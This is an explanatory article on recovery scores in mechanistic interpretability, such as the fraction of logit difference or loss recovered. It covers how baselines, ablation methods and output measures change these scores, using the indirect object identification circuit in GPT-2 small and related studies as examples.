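# Recovery scores in mechanistic interpretability: fraction of logit difference recovered and loss recovered

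## What a recovery score measures

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by working out the computations inside it. An explanation usually attributes a behaviour to a few internal parts of the network. To test it, researchers interfere with the network so that only those parts work as usual, then measure how much of the behaviour remains. A recovery score expresses the result as a fraction or percentage, where 0 percent corresponds to a deliberately disrupted run of the network and 100 percent to its normal run.

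### The model and its output

Most of this work concerns transformer language models, the type of network behind today's chatbots. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a number, the logit, and a higher logit means a more likely next token. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities:

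p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. The ratio of token a's probability to token b's is exp(z_a − z_b), where z_a and z_b are their logits. A logit difference of 0 therefore means that the two tokens are equally likely, and a difference of 2 means that a is about seven times as likely as b.

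Researchers usually measure a whole model's performance by its cross-entropy loss. At one position in a text, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 when p = 1 and 0.69 when p = 0.5, and it grows without limit as p approaches 0. Training lowers the average loss over a large body of text, and a lower average means better prediction.

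Inside the model, each token position has its own list of numbers, the residual stream, which starts out as a code for the token and its place in the text. Every layer adds something to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update at position i in layer l as

h_i(l) = h_i(l−1) + a_i(l) + m_i(l)

where h is the state of the stream, a the contribution of attention and m the contribution of the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention is the sum of several attention heads, each of which moves information from earlier positions to the current one. The MLP is a small two-layer network that processes each position separately. After the last layer the model turns the stream at the final position into logits. "Activation" is the general word for the numbers that any of these parts puts out on a particular prompt.

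### The running example: indirect object identification

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject, which already appears twice. They called the task indirect object identification (IOI) and generated prompts for it by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

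Their main output measure was the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The logit difference ignores every other word that could follow "gave a drink to". The right name had an average probability of only 49 percent, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on IOI is roughly 80 percent.

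A recovery score requires both the original prompt, called the clean prompt, and a corrupted prompt that resembles it but changes the answer. The simplest corruption here replaces the second "John" with "Mary": "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John", and the logit difference, still "Mary" minus "John", turns negative. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) corrupts its IOI prompts this way. Wang and colleagues instead put three unrelated names into the same templates. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives the example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", where neither Gary nor Nora is the better answer.

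### Patching, ablation and circuits

Activation patching uses both prompts in three runs. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt and records the output. In the third run, called the patched run, the researcher gives the model the corrupted prompt again but replaces one activation with its saved clean value, and all later parts of the model compute from that value. For example, the researcher could patch the output of head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), one of the heads that Wang and colleagues found to copy a name into the prediction. If the model's prediction after "Mary gave a drink to" then shifts towards "Mary", the output of head 9.9 carries information about which name comes next.

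Activation patching does not detect parts of the model that respond only to what the two prompts have in common. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them identifies the parts that process the person, but misses any part that only represents that the answer must be a country.

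Ablating a component removes its contribution. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with this method, perhaps because later components depend on the activation's average as a constant offset. They switched to mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over a reference dataset, removing what varies across the dataset and keeping what stays the same. They averaged over the three-name prompts, separately for each template. A head's averaged output can still reflect that a name appears at that position in the sentence, but not which name it is or that one of the names has appeared before. Resample ablation replaces the activation with its value on another prompt. When that prompt is the corrupted one, resample ablation is patching in the opposite direction, and Miller and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably.

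Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph whose nodes are parts such as attention heads and whose edges carry one part's output to another. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. To run a circuit by itself, they ablate every node outside it and record the logits. Their IOI circuit has 26 heads. Other researchers define a circuit by its edges, so the same head can pass its clean output to one later head and an ablated version to another.

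### The formula and its mirror

Let c be the value of the output measure in the clean run, b the baseline (its value in the run that counts as 0 percent), and y its value in the patched run. The recovery score is

R = (y − b) / (c − b)

The recovery score R is the fraction of the gap in logit difference or loss between the baseline and clean runs that the patch closes. R is 0 when the patched run does no better than the baseline and 1 when it reaches the clean value. Researchers usually report R as a percentage.

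Suppose the logit difference in the John and Mary example is 3.5 on the clean IOI prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one. These figures are invented, but the symmetry is reasonable because the corrupted prompt is also an ordinary IOI prompt, with the names' roles swapped. If patching a group of heads brings the logit difference to 1.4, then R = (1.4 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.7, so patching these heads recovers 70 percent of the gap between the corrupted and clean logit differences.

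In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) studied how the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refuses harmful requests. They measured the log-odds of a refusal, which were 4.943 in the normal model. Ablating 3,000 edges lowered them to −9.734. The researchers then restored one number at each token of the prompt, which measures how far the activation at layer 15 points along a direction associated with refusal. This raised the log-odds to 4.099, so R = (4.099 + 9.734) / (4.943 + 9.734), or 94.2 percent.

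The formula also works for measures where lower is better, because the signs cancel. The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* studies induction heads in a two-layer model, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. The model's loss on a selected set of tokens was 0.160. The loss rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received an unrelated text and the rest of the model received the right one, so c − b is −0.053. One experiment in the post recovered 90 percent of this difference, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.165 and a ratio of −0.048 / −0.053.

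For a circuit C, the patched value y is the output measure when C alone carries clean activations and everything else carries corrupted ones. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu write this version of the score as F(C) and set beside it the mirror formula

N(C) = (c − y′) / (c − b)

where y′ is the output measure when the circuit itself is ablated and everything else stays clean. N(C) measures how much the model loses without the circuit. It is 1 if ablating the circuit takes the model all the way down to the baseline, and 0 if nobody would notice the circuit's absence from the output measure.

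N(C) equals 1 minus the recovery score of everything outside C, because ablating C is the same as keeping only the rest. F and N would be equal if the effects of the circuit and the rest of the model simply added up. For refusal, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu found a connected circuit of 699 edges, out of 260,956 candidates, with an F of 98.8 percent and an N of 93.9 percent, measured by the layer-15 activation along the refusal direction. For sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, a circuit of 3,403 edges had an F of 82.0 percent and an N of 59.5 percent. The edges outside that circuit therefore recover 40.5 percent on their own. The two recovery scores sum to 122.5 percent, so part of the signal can travel through either the circuit or the edges outside it.

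### Adding clean activations and removing them

What a recovery score means depends on the direction of the patch as much as on the formula. In denoising, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and patches in clean activations to find which are enough to restore the behaviour. In noising, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and replaces clean activations with corrupted ones to find which clean activations are necessary for the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are different questions and illustrate the difference with a toy circuit.

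In a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies the information "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present there. The corrupted prompts are random words. Adding the head's clean output to a corrupted run does not restore the answer, because "Peace" is still missing, so R is 0. Removing the head's output from a clean run eliminates the correct answer, so the mirror score is 1. Adding the neuron's clean output to a corrupted run restores "Prize" by itself, because that output was computed from clean inputs. In another model, where two heads do the same job and either suffices, adding one of them to the corrupted run gives an R of 1, but removing it from the clean run does not change the answer.

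Miller and colleagues sort the possible tests of a circuit by the prompt on which the model runs and by the part that the researcher alters. If the circuit is right, the outcomes should be these:

| Prompt | Intervention | Expected outcome | Score near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ablate the circuit | Behaviour disappears | N |
| Corrupted | Add clean activations to the circuit | Behaviour returns | R |
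| Clean | Ablate everything outside the circuit | Behaviour stays | R |
| Corrupted | Add clean activations outside the circuit | Behaviour stays absent | N |

Both tests marked R measure whether the circuit is sufficient, but they can give different results. When a researcher adds a head's clean output to a corrupted run, that output reaches every later part of the model, including parts that the proposed circuit doesn't connect to the head. Ablating all the edges outside the circuit on a clean prompt blocks these other paths.

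### Where the score came from, and its names

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea of treating parts of a language model as intermediaries between input and output, and used it to study gender bias in neurons and attention heads. Meng and colleagues built on this with causal tracing, in which they corrupted a factual prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, then restored single activations. They reported the numerator and denominator of the recovery score separately. Over 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the best single state at the subject's last token raised it by 8.7, a recovery of about 47 percent. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) calculates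 this ratio for each fact, because the gap between clean and corrupted runs varies so much across models that raw gains are hard to compare.

The IOI paper extended the score to whole circuits. It reported that 26 heads achieve 87 percent of the model's logit difference, which is R with b set to zero. Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing, which treats an explanation as a claim about which activations can be resampled without changing the behaviour, and then resamples them. Its posts report the share of the loss that the explanation recovers. Papers on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a small number of active features, adopted the loss version, usually with zero ablation as the baseline.

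Each line of work has kept its own vocabulary, and the same ratio appears under all of these names:

| Name | Output measure | What counts as 0 percent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized logit difference | Logit difference | Corrupted run | Zhang and Nanda |
| Normalized AIE (average indirect effect) | Probability of the right answer | Run with noise on the subject | Park and Jo |
| Logit difference recovered | Logit difference | A logit difference of zero | Miller and colleagues |
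| Faithfulness, or normalized faithfulness | Varies | Corrupted run | Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu |
| Percentage of loss recovered, or restored | Cross-entropy loss | Run with the tested parts resampled | *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* |
| Loss recovered | Cross-entropy loss | Usually zero ablation | Sparse autoencoder papers |

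## Choosing the clean and corrupted baselines

The recovery score divides by the gap c − b, so changing the baseline changes the score even when the circuit and its output stay the same. The baseline depends on which corrupted prompt or ablation the researcher chooses, and researchers have used several on the IOI task alone.

### How the score moves with the baseline

Subtracting R from 1 gives the part of the gap that the patch leaves unrecovered:

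1 − R = (c − y) / (c − b)

The numerator c − y is the shortfall, the distance by which the patched run misses the clean value, and it does not contain b. Lowering b only enlarges the denominator, so the same shortfall becomes a smaller fraction of the gap. The derivative of R with respect to b expresses this as a rate:

dR/db = (y − c) / (c − b)²

If y is below c, the derivative is negative, so R rises as b falls and approaches 1 as b goes to minus infinity, however poor the patched run is. If y is above c, the derivative is positive, and lowering b reduces R towards 1. The derivative has the square of c − b in its denominator, so R is most sensitive to b when that gap is small.

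Suppose the logit difference in the John and Mary example is 3.5 in the clean run, and a circuit running alone reaches 3.0. The shortfall is 0.5, and three plausible baselines give three scores:

| Baseline b | What the model does at the baseline | Gap c − b | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | Still leans towards "Mary" | 2.5 | 80 percent |
| 0 | Finds both names equally likely | 3.5 | 86 percent |
| −3.5 | Prefers "John" as strongly as it preferred "Mary" | 7.0 | 93 percent |

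A baseline of +1 could come from a corruption that removes only part of the information the model needs. For example, an average over ordinary IOI prompts would still encode that a name occurs twice, so Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three different names instead.

A reader can convert a score from baseline b₁ to baseline b₂ if the paper reports enough raw values:

1 − R₂ = (1 − R₁) × (c − b₁) / (c − b₂)

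Moving the corrupted baseline b from 0 to −c, where c is the clean logit difference, doubles the gap between the two baselines and halves the unrecovered fraction, so a score of 80 percent becomes 90 percent and 60 percent becomes 80 percent. The same arithmetic applies to loss recovered for sparse autoencoders, where the usual baseline is zero ablation and its loss can be very far from the clean loss.

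The clean value also depends on the choice of prompts. Wang and colleagues wrote prompts in which both names occur twice, by adding a short sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", before John gives her something. On these prompts, the full model's logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time. With b = 0, a circuit with a logit difference 0.46 below the full model's would score 87 percent on the ordinary prompts and 63 percent on these.

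A score of 100 percent means the patched run matches the model, which may itself be wrong. GPT-2 XL answered only 49 percent of the factual prompts correctly in one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments. Some researchers therefore drop the prompts on which the model does badly. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) tested circuits in GPT-2 small on six tasks. One of these, naming a category ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems"), is hard for small models, so they kept only the 198 prompts on which the probability of the right answers exceeded that of the wrong ones by at least 0.1. This filter also removes prompts with very small gaps, which would make the score unstable.

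### What a score of 50 percent means

When the corrupted prompt swaps the names, b is about −c, so a score of 50 percent corresponds to a logit difference of about 0, where "Mary" and "John" are about equally likely. When b is near 0, the same score corresponds to half the clean logit difference. In the example, half is 1.75, which still makes "Mary" about six times as likely as "John".

Hanna and colleagues use tasks of both kinds. For IOI, they change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "John" and "Mary" about equally likely, so b is near 0. Their gender-bias task measures how strongly the model prefers "she" over "he" after "The nurse said that". The corrupted prompt replaces "nurse" with "man", which makes the model prefer "he", so b is negative.

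They normalize the scores to compare tasks whose output measures have different ranges, and they look for small circuits that recover at least 85 percent. In the John and Mary example, 85 percent requires a logit difference of 2.98 if b is 0, but only 2.45 if b is −3.5, so the permitted shortfall doubles from about 0.53 to 1.05. Other things being equal, a fixed threshold is therefore looser on tasks where the corruption reverses the answer.

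### When the baseline changes the ranking of circuits

For fixed b and c, R is a straight line in y with slope 1 / (c − b), which is positive as long as the clean value exceeds the baseline. A circuit with a higher y therefore has a higher R for every choice of b, and the baseline cannot change the order of two circuits that share it. It does change how far apart they look:

R_A − R_B = (y_A − y_B) / (c − b)

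If the clean logit difference is 3.5, circuits that reach logit differences of 3.0 and 2.0 score 86 and 57 percent with a corrupted baseline of b = 0, and 93 and 79 percent with b = −3.5. The lower baseline halves the gap between their scores.

This argument assumes that y stays fixed, but a new corrupted prompt or ablation usually changes y too, because it changes the activations that the parts outside the circuit receive. Suppose that circuit A omits a head that carries information about the names, while circuit B includes it. Mean ablation replaces the missing head's output with a neutral average, and y is 3.0 for A and 2.8 for B. Resample ablation from the name-swapped prompt replaces it with an output that favours "John", and y falls to 2.0 for A and 2.5 for B.

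Under mean ablation, with a baseline of 0, A scores 86 percent and B scores 80 percent. Under resample ablation, with a baseline of −3.5, B scores 86 percent and A scores 79 percent. With a baseline of 0, B would still lead under resample ablation, by 71 to 57 percent, so the ranking changed because the ablation changed y.

### Three baselines in use

Wang and colleagues don't subtract a baseline. They define faithfulness as the absolute difference between the full model's average logit difference and the circuit's, which was 0.46. This is 13 percent of the full model's 3.56, so the published figure is 87 percent. If they had used a name-swapped run with a logit difference of −3.56 as the baseline, the same shortfall would have given 94 percent.

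A logit difference of zero is a sensible baseline for this test, which ablated only attention heads and left the embeddings and MLPs alone. Information about the names can reach the last position only through attention heads, so mean-ablating every head makes the last position independent of which names the prompt contains. Because the names are random, the logit difference should then average about 0.

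Dividing by the clean value alone is harder to interpret when the ablated model favours the wrong answer. *A Implies B* (2024) studies how the language model Gemma-2-9B solves small logic puzzles. A typical puzzle states that "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", lists which of A, B and D are true, and asks for the truth value of C. The corrupted prompt asks about E instead, which changes the first word of the correct answer. The researchers kept a circuit of 13 attention heads clean, gave all other heads their activations from the corrupted prompt, and divided the resulting logit difference by the full model's.

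The full circuit scored 0.94 on this scale, and keeping no heads gave −1.0. Without the heads that process the stated facts, the circuit scored 0.17. The researchers conclude that removing any one of the four families of heads makes the effect almost trivial. With −1.0 as the baseline, the full circuit recovers 97 percent, and the circuit without the fact-processing heads still recovers 58.5 percent. Removing just one of the other three families leaves 30, 1.5 or −5.5 percent, depending on the family.

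For the fact-processing heads, "almost trivial" fairly describes the margin, which is only a sixth of the full model's. But the remaining heads still move the model from a firm preference for the wrong answer to a slight preference for the right one, and the ratio without a baseline does not show this.

Zhang and Nanda, like Hanna and colleagues, subtract the value from the corrupted run. A third option is to ablate every component, leaving an empty circuit, and use the result as b. If this is the same ablation that produced y, zero percent means that the circuit contributes nothing under that ablation. Hanna and colleagues point out that if the ablation patches every edge with activations from the corrupted prompt, the empty circuit is equivalent to the corrupted run. With mean or zero ablation, the two can differ.

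The empty circuit's accuracy can depend heavily on the ablation. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit in Pythia 2.8B that recalls whether a famous athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean-ablating the whole model gives about 33 percent accuracy, the same as guessing. Resample-ablating it gives 0 percent, because the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport and the model answers with that athlete's sport.

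If the full model were always right and a circuit were right on 60 percent of prompts, the circuit would recover 40 percent of the gap from the first baseline and 60 percent of the gap from the second. The real circuit scored 0 percent accuracy under resample ablation. Miller and colleagues do not fault the researchers who found it, who wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have the full circuit.

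### What a corrupted prompt removes

The corrupted prompt sets the baseline b and determines which information a patch can trace. Heimersheim and Nanda list the options for IOI. The last column below gives the expected baseline for the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which depends on whether the corrupted prompt favours "John" or neither name.

| Names in the corrupted prompt (clean: John and Mary … John) | What patching traces | Expected b |
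|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | Which name is the indirect object, and its position | About −c |
| Mary and John … Mary | Which name is the indirect object, but not its position | About −c |
| Alice and Bob … Alice | Where the model represents the names | Near 0 |
| John and Mary … Alice | What is specific to IOI, for example that a name occurs twice | Near 0 |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the relevant components | Near 0 |

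The second row keeps the indirect object in second place, so a head that encodes only the indirect object's position has the same activation on the clean and corrupted prompts, and patching it has no effect. In the first row, the indirect object's position changes from second to first, so patching the same head does have an effect. The two corruptions have the same expected baseline but give different scores for this head.

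Zhang and Nanda found a similar effect when they varied which words they corrupted. Wang and colleagues call head 9.9 and two similar heads name movers. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the subject's second occurrence, patching one head at a time missed most of the name movers. When they instead corrupted the subject's first occurrence and the indirect object, almost all the techniques they tried found all three name movers. They suggest that changing the values of these two names but not their positions highlights where the model processes the values.

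### Random noise or replaced words

Researchers can also corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to token embeddings, as Meng and colleagues did. Zhang and Nanda tested this method using Gaussian noise with three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. They compared it with replacing the key words with similar ones of the same token length, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" became "The Colosseum is in". The replacement produces an ordinary factual prompt with its own answer, whereas the noised embeddings do not correspond to any text.

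For factual recall, Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts and patched the MLP outputs of GPT-2 XL at the last token of the subject, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time. Meng and colleagues had concluded that facts pass through the MLPs of the early and middle layers at this token. Zhang and Nanda reproduced a clear peak around layer 16 when they corrupted the prompts with noise, but the peak was barely visible when they replaced words instead. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

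They do not conclude that the noise results are illusory or inflated. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, word replacement concentrated the effects more strongly than noise did.

Zhang and Nanda's IOI experiments give evidence about the cause. They patched single heads on 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect. When they measured the probability of the correct name, word replacement detected one of the three name movers and noise detected none. Neither method came close to finding the whole circuit. Noise also made head 0.10 appear to harm the model's performance, although this head normally helps by signalling that a name has occurred before. The head is in the first layer and reads the noised embeddings directly, and they found that its usual attention pattern largely disappeared.

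The name movers also behaved abnormally under noise. On clean prompts, they put an average of 58% of their attention on the indirect object. With replaced words, the pattern was the same except that the two names exchanged roles. Under noise, they split their attention almost evenly between the names, with 26% on the indirect object and 21% on the first occurrence of the subject. The noise had therefore disrupted the heads that copy the name, as well as removing the information about which name to copy.

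This disruption affects the recovery score. Four S-inhibition heads normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. When Zhang and Nanda restored the clean values of these heads, the normalized logit difference was 1.04 with word replacement and 0.49 with noise. The model and the intervention were the same in both cases, but in the noised run the name movers could not respond normally to the restored signal. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and suspect that noise also reaches the name movers by other routes.

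The result of a noised run also depends on the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the model can sometimes still produce the right answer when the noise is only slightly weaker than in Meng and colleagues' setting. The corrupted baseline is then close to the clean value, and the small gap makes the score unreliable.

### Testing one circuit in several ways

Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies that tested whole circuits and found that each differed from all the others in at least one choice of method, such as whether to ablate nodes or edges, which values to replace them with, or at which token positions. They then re-ran the test of the IOI circuit with different choices but the same formula, which subtracts no baseline, so every change in the score came from y.

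Wang and colleagues had ablated nodes. Their circuit also specifies at which positions in the sentence each head matters, and they took this into account. They computed each average activation from about seven prompts per template. Changing these choices had the following effects:

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
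| Use resample ablation from three-name prompts instead of mean ablation | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position, whatever positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the average activations from more prompts | Higher, rising steadily with the number |
| Use only prompts of the form "Mary and John … John" instead of "John and Mary … John" | Lower |

Wang and colleagues describe their circuit in terms of edges and token positions, so ablating edges at specific positions best matches their claim. This gave a median score well over 100 percent, while some other combinations gave scores below 0. Miller and colleagues argue that, had the original researchers seen these results, they would have trusted the circuit much less and might have included different edges. A 2026 study, discussed in a later section, also found a large effect, reporting 0.956 or 0.644 for the manually found IOI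 circuit depending on the ablation.

The number of prompts changes the score of the same circuit, probably because an average over more prompts is more neutral. An average over seven prompts still carries traces of the particular names in them, and these traces fade as the dataset grows.

Hanna and colleagues expected mean ablation and patching from corrupted prompts (resample ablation) to give similar results. Miller and colleagues' IOI experiments only partly contradict this, because the difference was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges, and Hanna and colleagues work with edges. A circuit for completing Python docstrings in a four-layer attention-only model is a clearer counterexample. With edge ablation, it did much better under mean than under resample ablation. Its discoverers had used resample ablation on nodes. Miller and colleagues conclude that resample ablation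 on edges would have given them less confidence in the circuit, and that mean ablation on edges might have given them more.

### One model with two correct circuits

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained model, so a low score may reflect an incomplete circuit or an unsuitable test. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so the researcher knows exactly which algorithm the model implements.

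One of their two compiled models reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are x. For the sequence y, x, z, x, w, the correct output is 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4. The model has two layers with one attention head each, but doesn't use the first layer's head or the second layer's MLP. One edge runs directly from the input to the second layer's head, which uses only the position of each letter from this edge.

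Resample ablation and zero ablation give different circuits for the same weights, and both results are correct. The third letter is in third place in every sequence, so when resample ablation replaces the activation of an edge that carries positional information with the activation from another sequence, the positional information stays the same. The output does not change, so the edge does not belong in the circuit. Zero ablation deletes the positional information and breaks the computation, so the edge does belong in the circuit.

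This ambiguity had already affected a comparison of methods. Conmy and colleagues used the compiled models to test three algorithms that find circuits automatically, and they defined the correct circuit as the edges needed under zero ablation. The algorithms use resample ablation or approximate it, so they did not fully recover that circuit. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit as the edges needed under resample ablation and adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges instead of nodes. All three algorithms then recovered the circuit perfectly.

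Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines the task. In the compiled model, the researcher must decide whether working out each letter's position is part of computing the proportion. The prompts alone do not settle this, so "the circuit for this task" has no definite meaning until the researcher also specifies the ablation and the output measure. The algebra of the baseline supports a weaker claim, because changing b only rescales circuits' scores, while changing the ablation can change which circuit deserves the highest score.

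### What each choice suits

For IOI, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that determines whether the model outputs a name at all. Mean ablation suits a researcher who assumes that a name comes next and wants to know how the model picks the right one. Zero ablation can push activations far outside their normal range and cause the model to fail even when the ablated part is unimportant, which may explain the noisy results that Wang and colleagues got from it.

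Resample ablation from a corrupted prompt suits questions about one specific difference between two prompts. The replacement activations come from a real run of the model, although combining them with clean activations can still create states that no prompt produces. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer resample ablation to ablation with zeros or averages. For exploring a model, they recommend corrupted prompts that differ as little as possible from the clean ones, which helps identify what each component tracks. For confirming a proposed circuit, they recommend a wide range of prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to process. The researcher then corrupts every component outside the circuit and checks whether the behaviour survives.

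Zhang and Nanda recommend word replacement over noise where possible. Noise remains an option when no similar words exist or when the replacement would have a different number of tokens, which would shift the positions of all later tokens.

Miller and colleagues think two of the other choices have clear answers. A researcher who describes a circuit by its edges should ablate edges to test it, and one who specifies token positions should ablate according to those positions.

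Subtracting no baseline works well when the fully ablated model's logit difference is near zero, as in Wang and colleagues' test. It works poorly for the logic puzzles, because the fully ablated model gives the wrong answer a higher logit than the right one. The corrupted run is the natural baseline when the patch takes its activations from that run. The empty circuit works well for comparing ablations because it gives each ablation its own 0 percent point, but the percentages should still be compared with care because the gap between the full model and the empty circuit differs across ablations.

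## Choosing the output measure: logit difference, probability or KL divergence

Changing the baseline rescales a recovery score linearly, while changing the output measure can rescale it nonlinearly. For example, the same patched run can score 25 percent in logit difference, 10 percent in the probability of the right answer and 48 percent in KL divergence. All three measures are in common use, and researchers disagree about which one to prefer.

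### The measures and their normalized forms

Let r be the right answer on the clean prompt and w the chosen wrong answer, with logits z_r and z_w and probabilities p_r and p_w. The logit difference LD = z_r − z_w goes straight into the general formula R = (y − b) / (c − b), with the corrupted run as the baseline, and the score for probability uses p_r in its place. Because p_r / p_w equals exp(LD), an identity connects the two measures:

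p_r = (p_r + p_w) × 1 / (1 + exp(−LD))

The right answer's probability is the product of two factors. The first is the probability that the next token is one of the two answers. The second is the right answer's share of that probability, which equals the sigmoid of the logit difference (LD), an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and is steepest at LD = 0. For GPT-2 small on IOI, the average logit difference of 3.56 corresponds to a share of 97 percent, but the right name's average probability is only 49 percent because about half of the probability goes to other words.

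KL divergence compares the whole output. If P(i) is the probability of token i in the clean run and Q(i) its probability in another run, the divergence is

D = Σ_i P(i) ln(P(i) / Q(i))

Each token counts in proportion to its clean probability. For the clean run itself D is 0, so c = 0 in the general formula, and the score becomes

R_KL = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (0 − D_corrupted) = 1 − D_patched / D_corrupted

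### A worked comparison

Consider a model with only two possible answers, so that p_r is exactly the sigmoid of LD. Its logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. The right answer therefore has a probability of 0.982 in the clean run and 0.018 in the corrupted run, and the corrupted run's KL divergence from the clean run is 3.86. The table gives the recovery scores for four patched runs, including scores based on the logarithm of p_r, another common measure.

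| Patched logit difference | p_r | Logit difference score | Probability score | Log-probability score | KL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 25% | 10% | 47% | 48% |
| 0 | 0.500 | 50% | 50% | 83% | 84% |
| 2 | 0.881 | 75% | 90% | 97% | 98% |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 150% | 102% | 100% | 99% |

All the columns describe the same four runs. In the second row, the model gives the two answers equal probability, and the score is 50 or 84 percent depending on the measure. With a threshold of 85 percent, the run in the third row passes on probability and KL divergence but fails on logit difference. A threshold therefore means little unless the paper also names the measure.

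The log-probability and KL columns are almost equal because the clean run gives its answer r a probability P(r) close to 1. The sum in D then has one large term, and D is approximately −ln Q(r). The two measures differ more when the clean run spreads its probability over many tokens, as GPT-2 small does on IOI.

### Why logit difference is nearly additive

At the last position, the residual stream h is the sum of the token's initial code and the outputs of all the attention heads and MLPs. The model first applies layer normalization, which rescales the stream to a standard size. It then computes each token's logit as the dot product of the rescaled stream with a fixed vector for that token. Leaving out constant terms,

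LD = (u_r − u_w) · h / s = Σ_k (u_r − u_w) · o_k / s

where u_r and u_w are the vectors for the two answers, o_k is the output of component k, and s is the scale that layer normalization divides by. Each component contributes its own term to the sum. If s stayed fixed, these contributions would add exactly. In practice s depends on the whole stream, so a patch that changes the stream's size slightly changes every term.

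The sum also covers only direct contributions. A head's output can change what later heads compute, and those indirect effects need not add up. Heimersheim and Nanda accept this limit but argue that logit difference is still the natural unit for transformers, because a component can easily add a fixed amount to it. In their example, a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 adds 1 to the logit difference in the John and Mary prompt, whatever the other components do.

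A component's effect on probability depends on the model's current LD. In the two-answer model, the slope of p_r with respect to LD is p_r(1 − p_r), which is 0.25 at LD = 0 and 0.018 at LD = 4 or −4. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 or 40 percentage points.

Suppose four heads each add 2 to the logit difference and together move it from −4 to 4. A researcher who restores one of them in the corrupted run gets the first row of the table:

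| Measure | Score for restoring one head | Sum over the four heads | Loss from ablating one head in the clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| Probability | 10% | 42% | 10% |
| KL divergence | 48% | 192% | 2% |

Only the logit difference divides the credit evenly among the heads and gives a total of 100 percent. With KL divergence, each head looks important when restored and almost irrelevant when removed, although it does the same thing in both experiments. Part of the difference between denoising and noising results can therefore come from the measure rather than the structure of the circuit.

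### Evidence that probability changes the findings

Zhang and Nanda compared the measures by extending their factual-recall experiment from the last subject token to every token position, again patching a window of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. They summed the effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
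|---|---|---|
| Replaced words | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token clearly dominates when the effect is measured in probability. When it is measured in logit difference, that token's lead is small if the researchers replace words, and the middle tokens have the larger total if they add noise. Zhang and Nanda found the same tendency with other window sizes and in GPT-J. Nobody knows the true ratio, so we cannot tell from the experiment which measure is right, but much of the apparent concentration at the last token depends on the measure.

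The sigmoid would produce a pattern like this. Near the corrupted baseline the curve bends upwards, so it exaggerates large effects relative to small ones. In the two-answer model, a patch that adds 4 to the corrupted logit difference scores twice as high as one that adds 2 when measured by logit difference, but almost five times as high when measured by probability.

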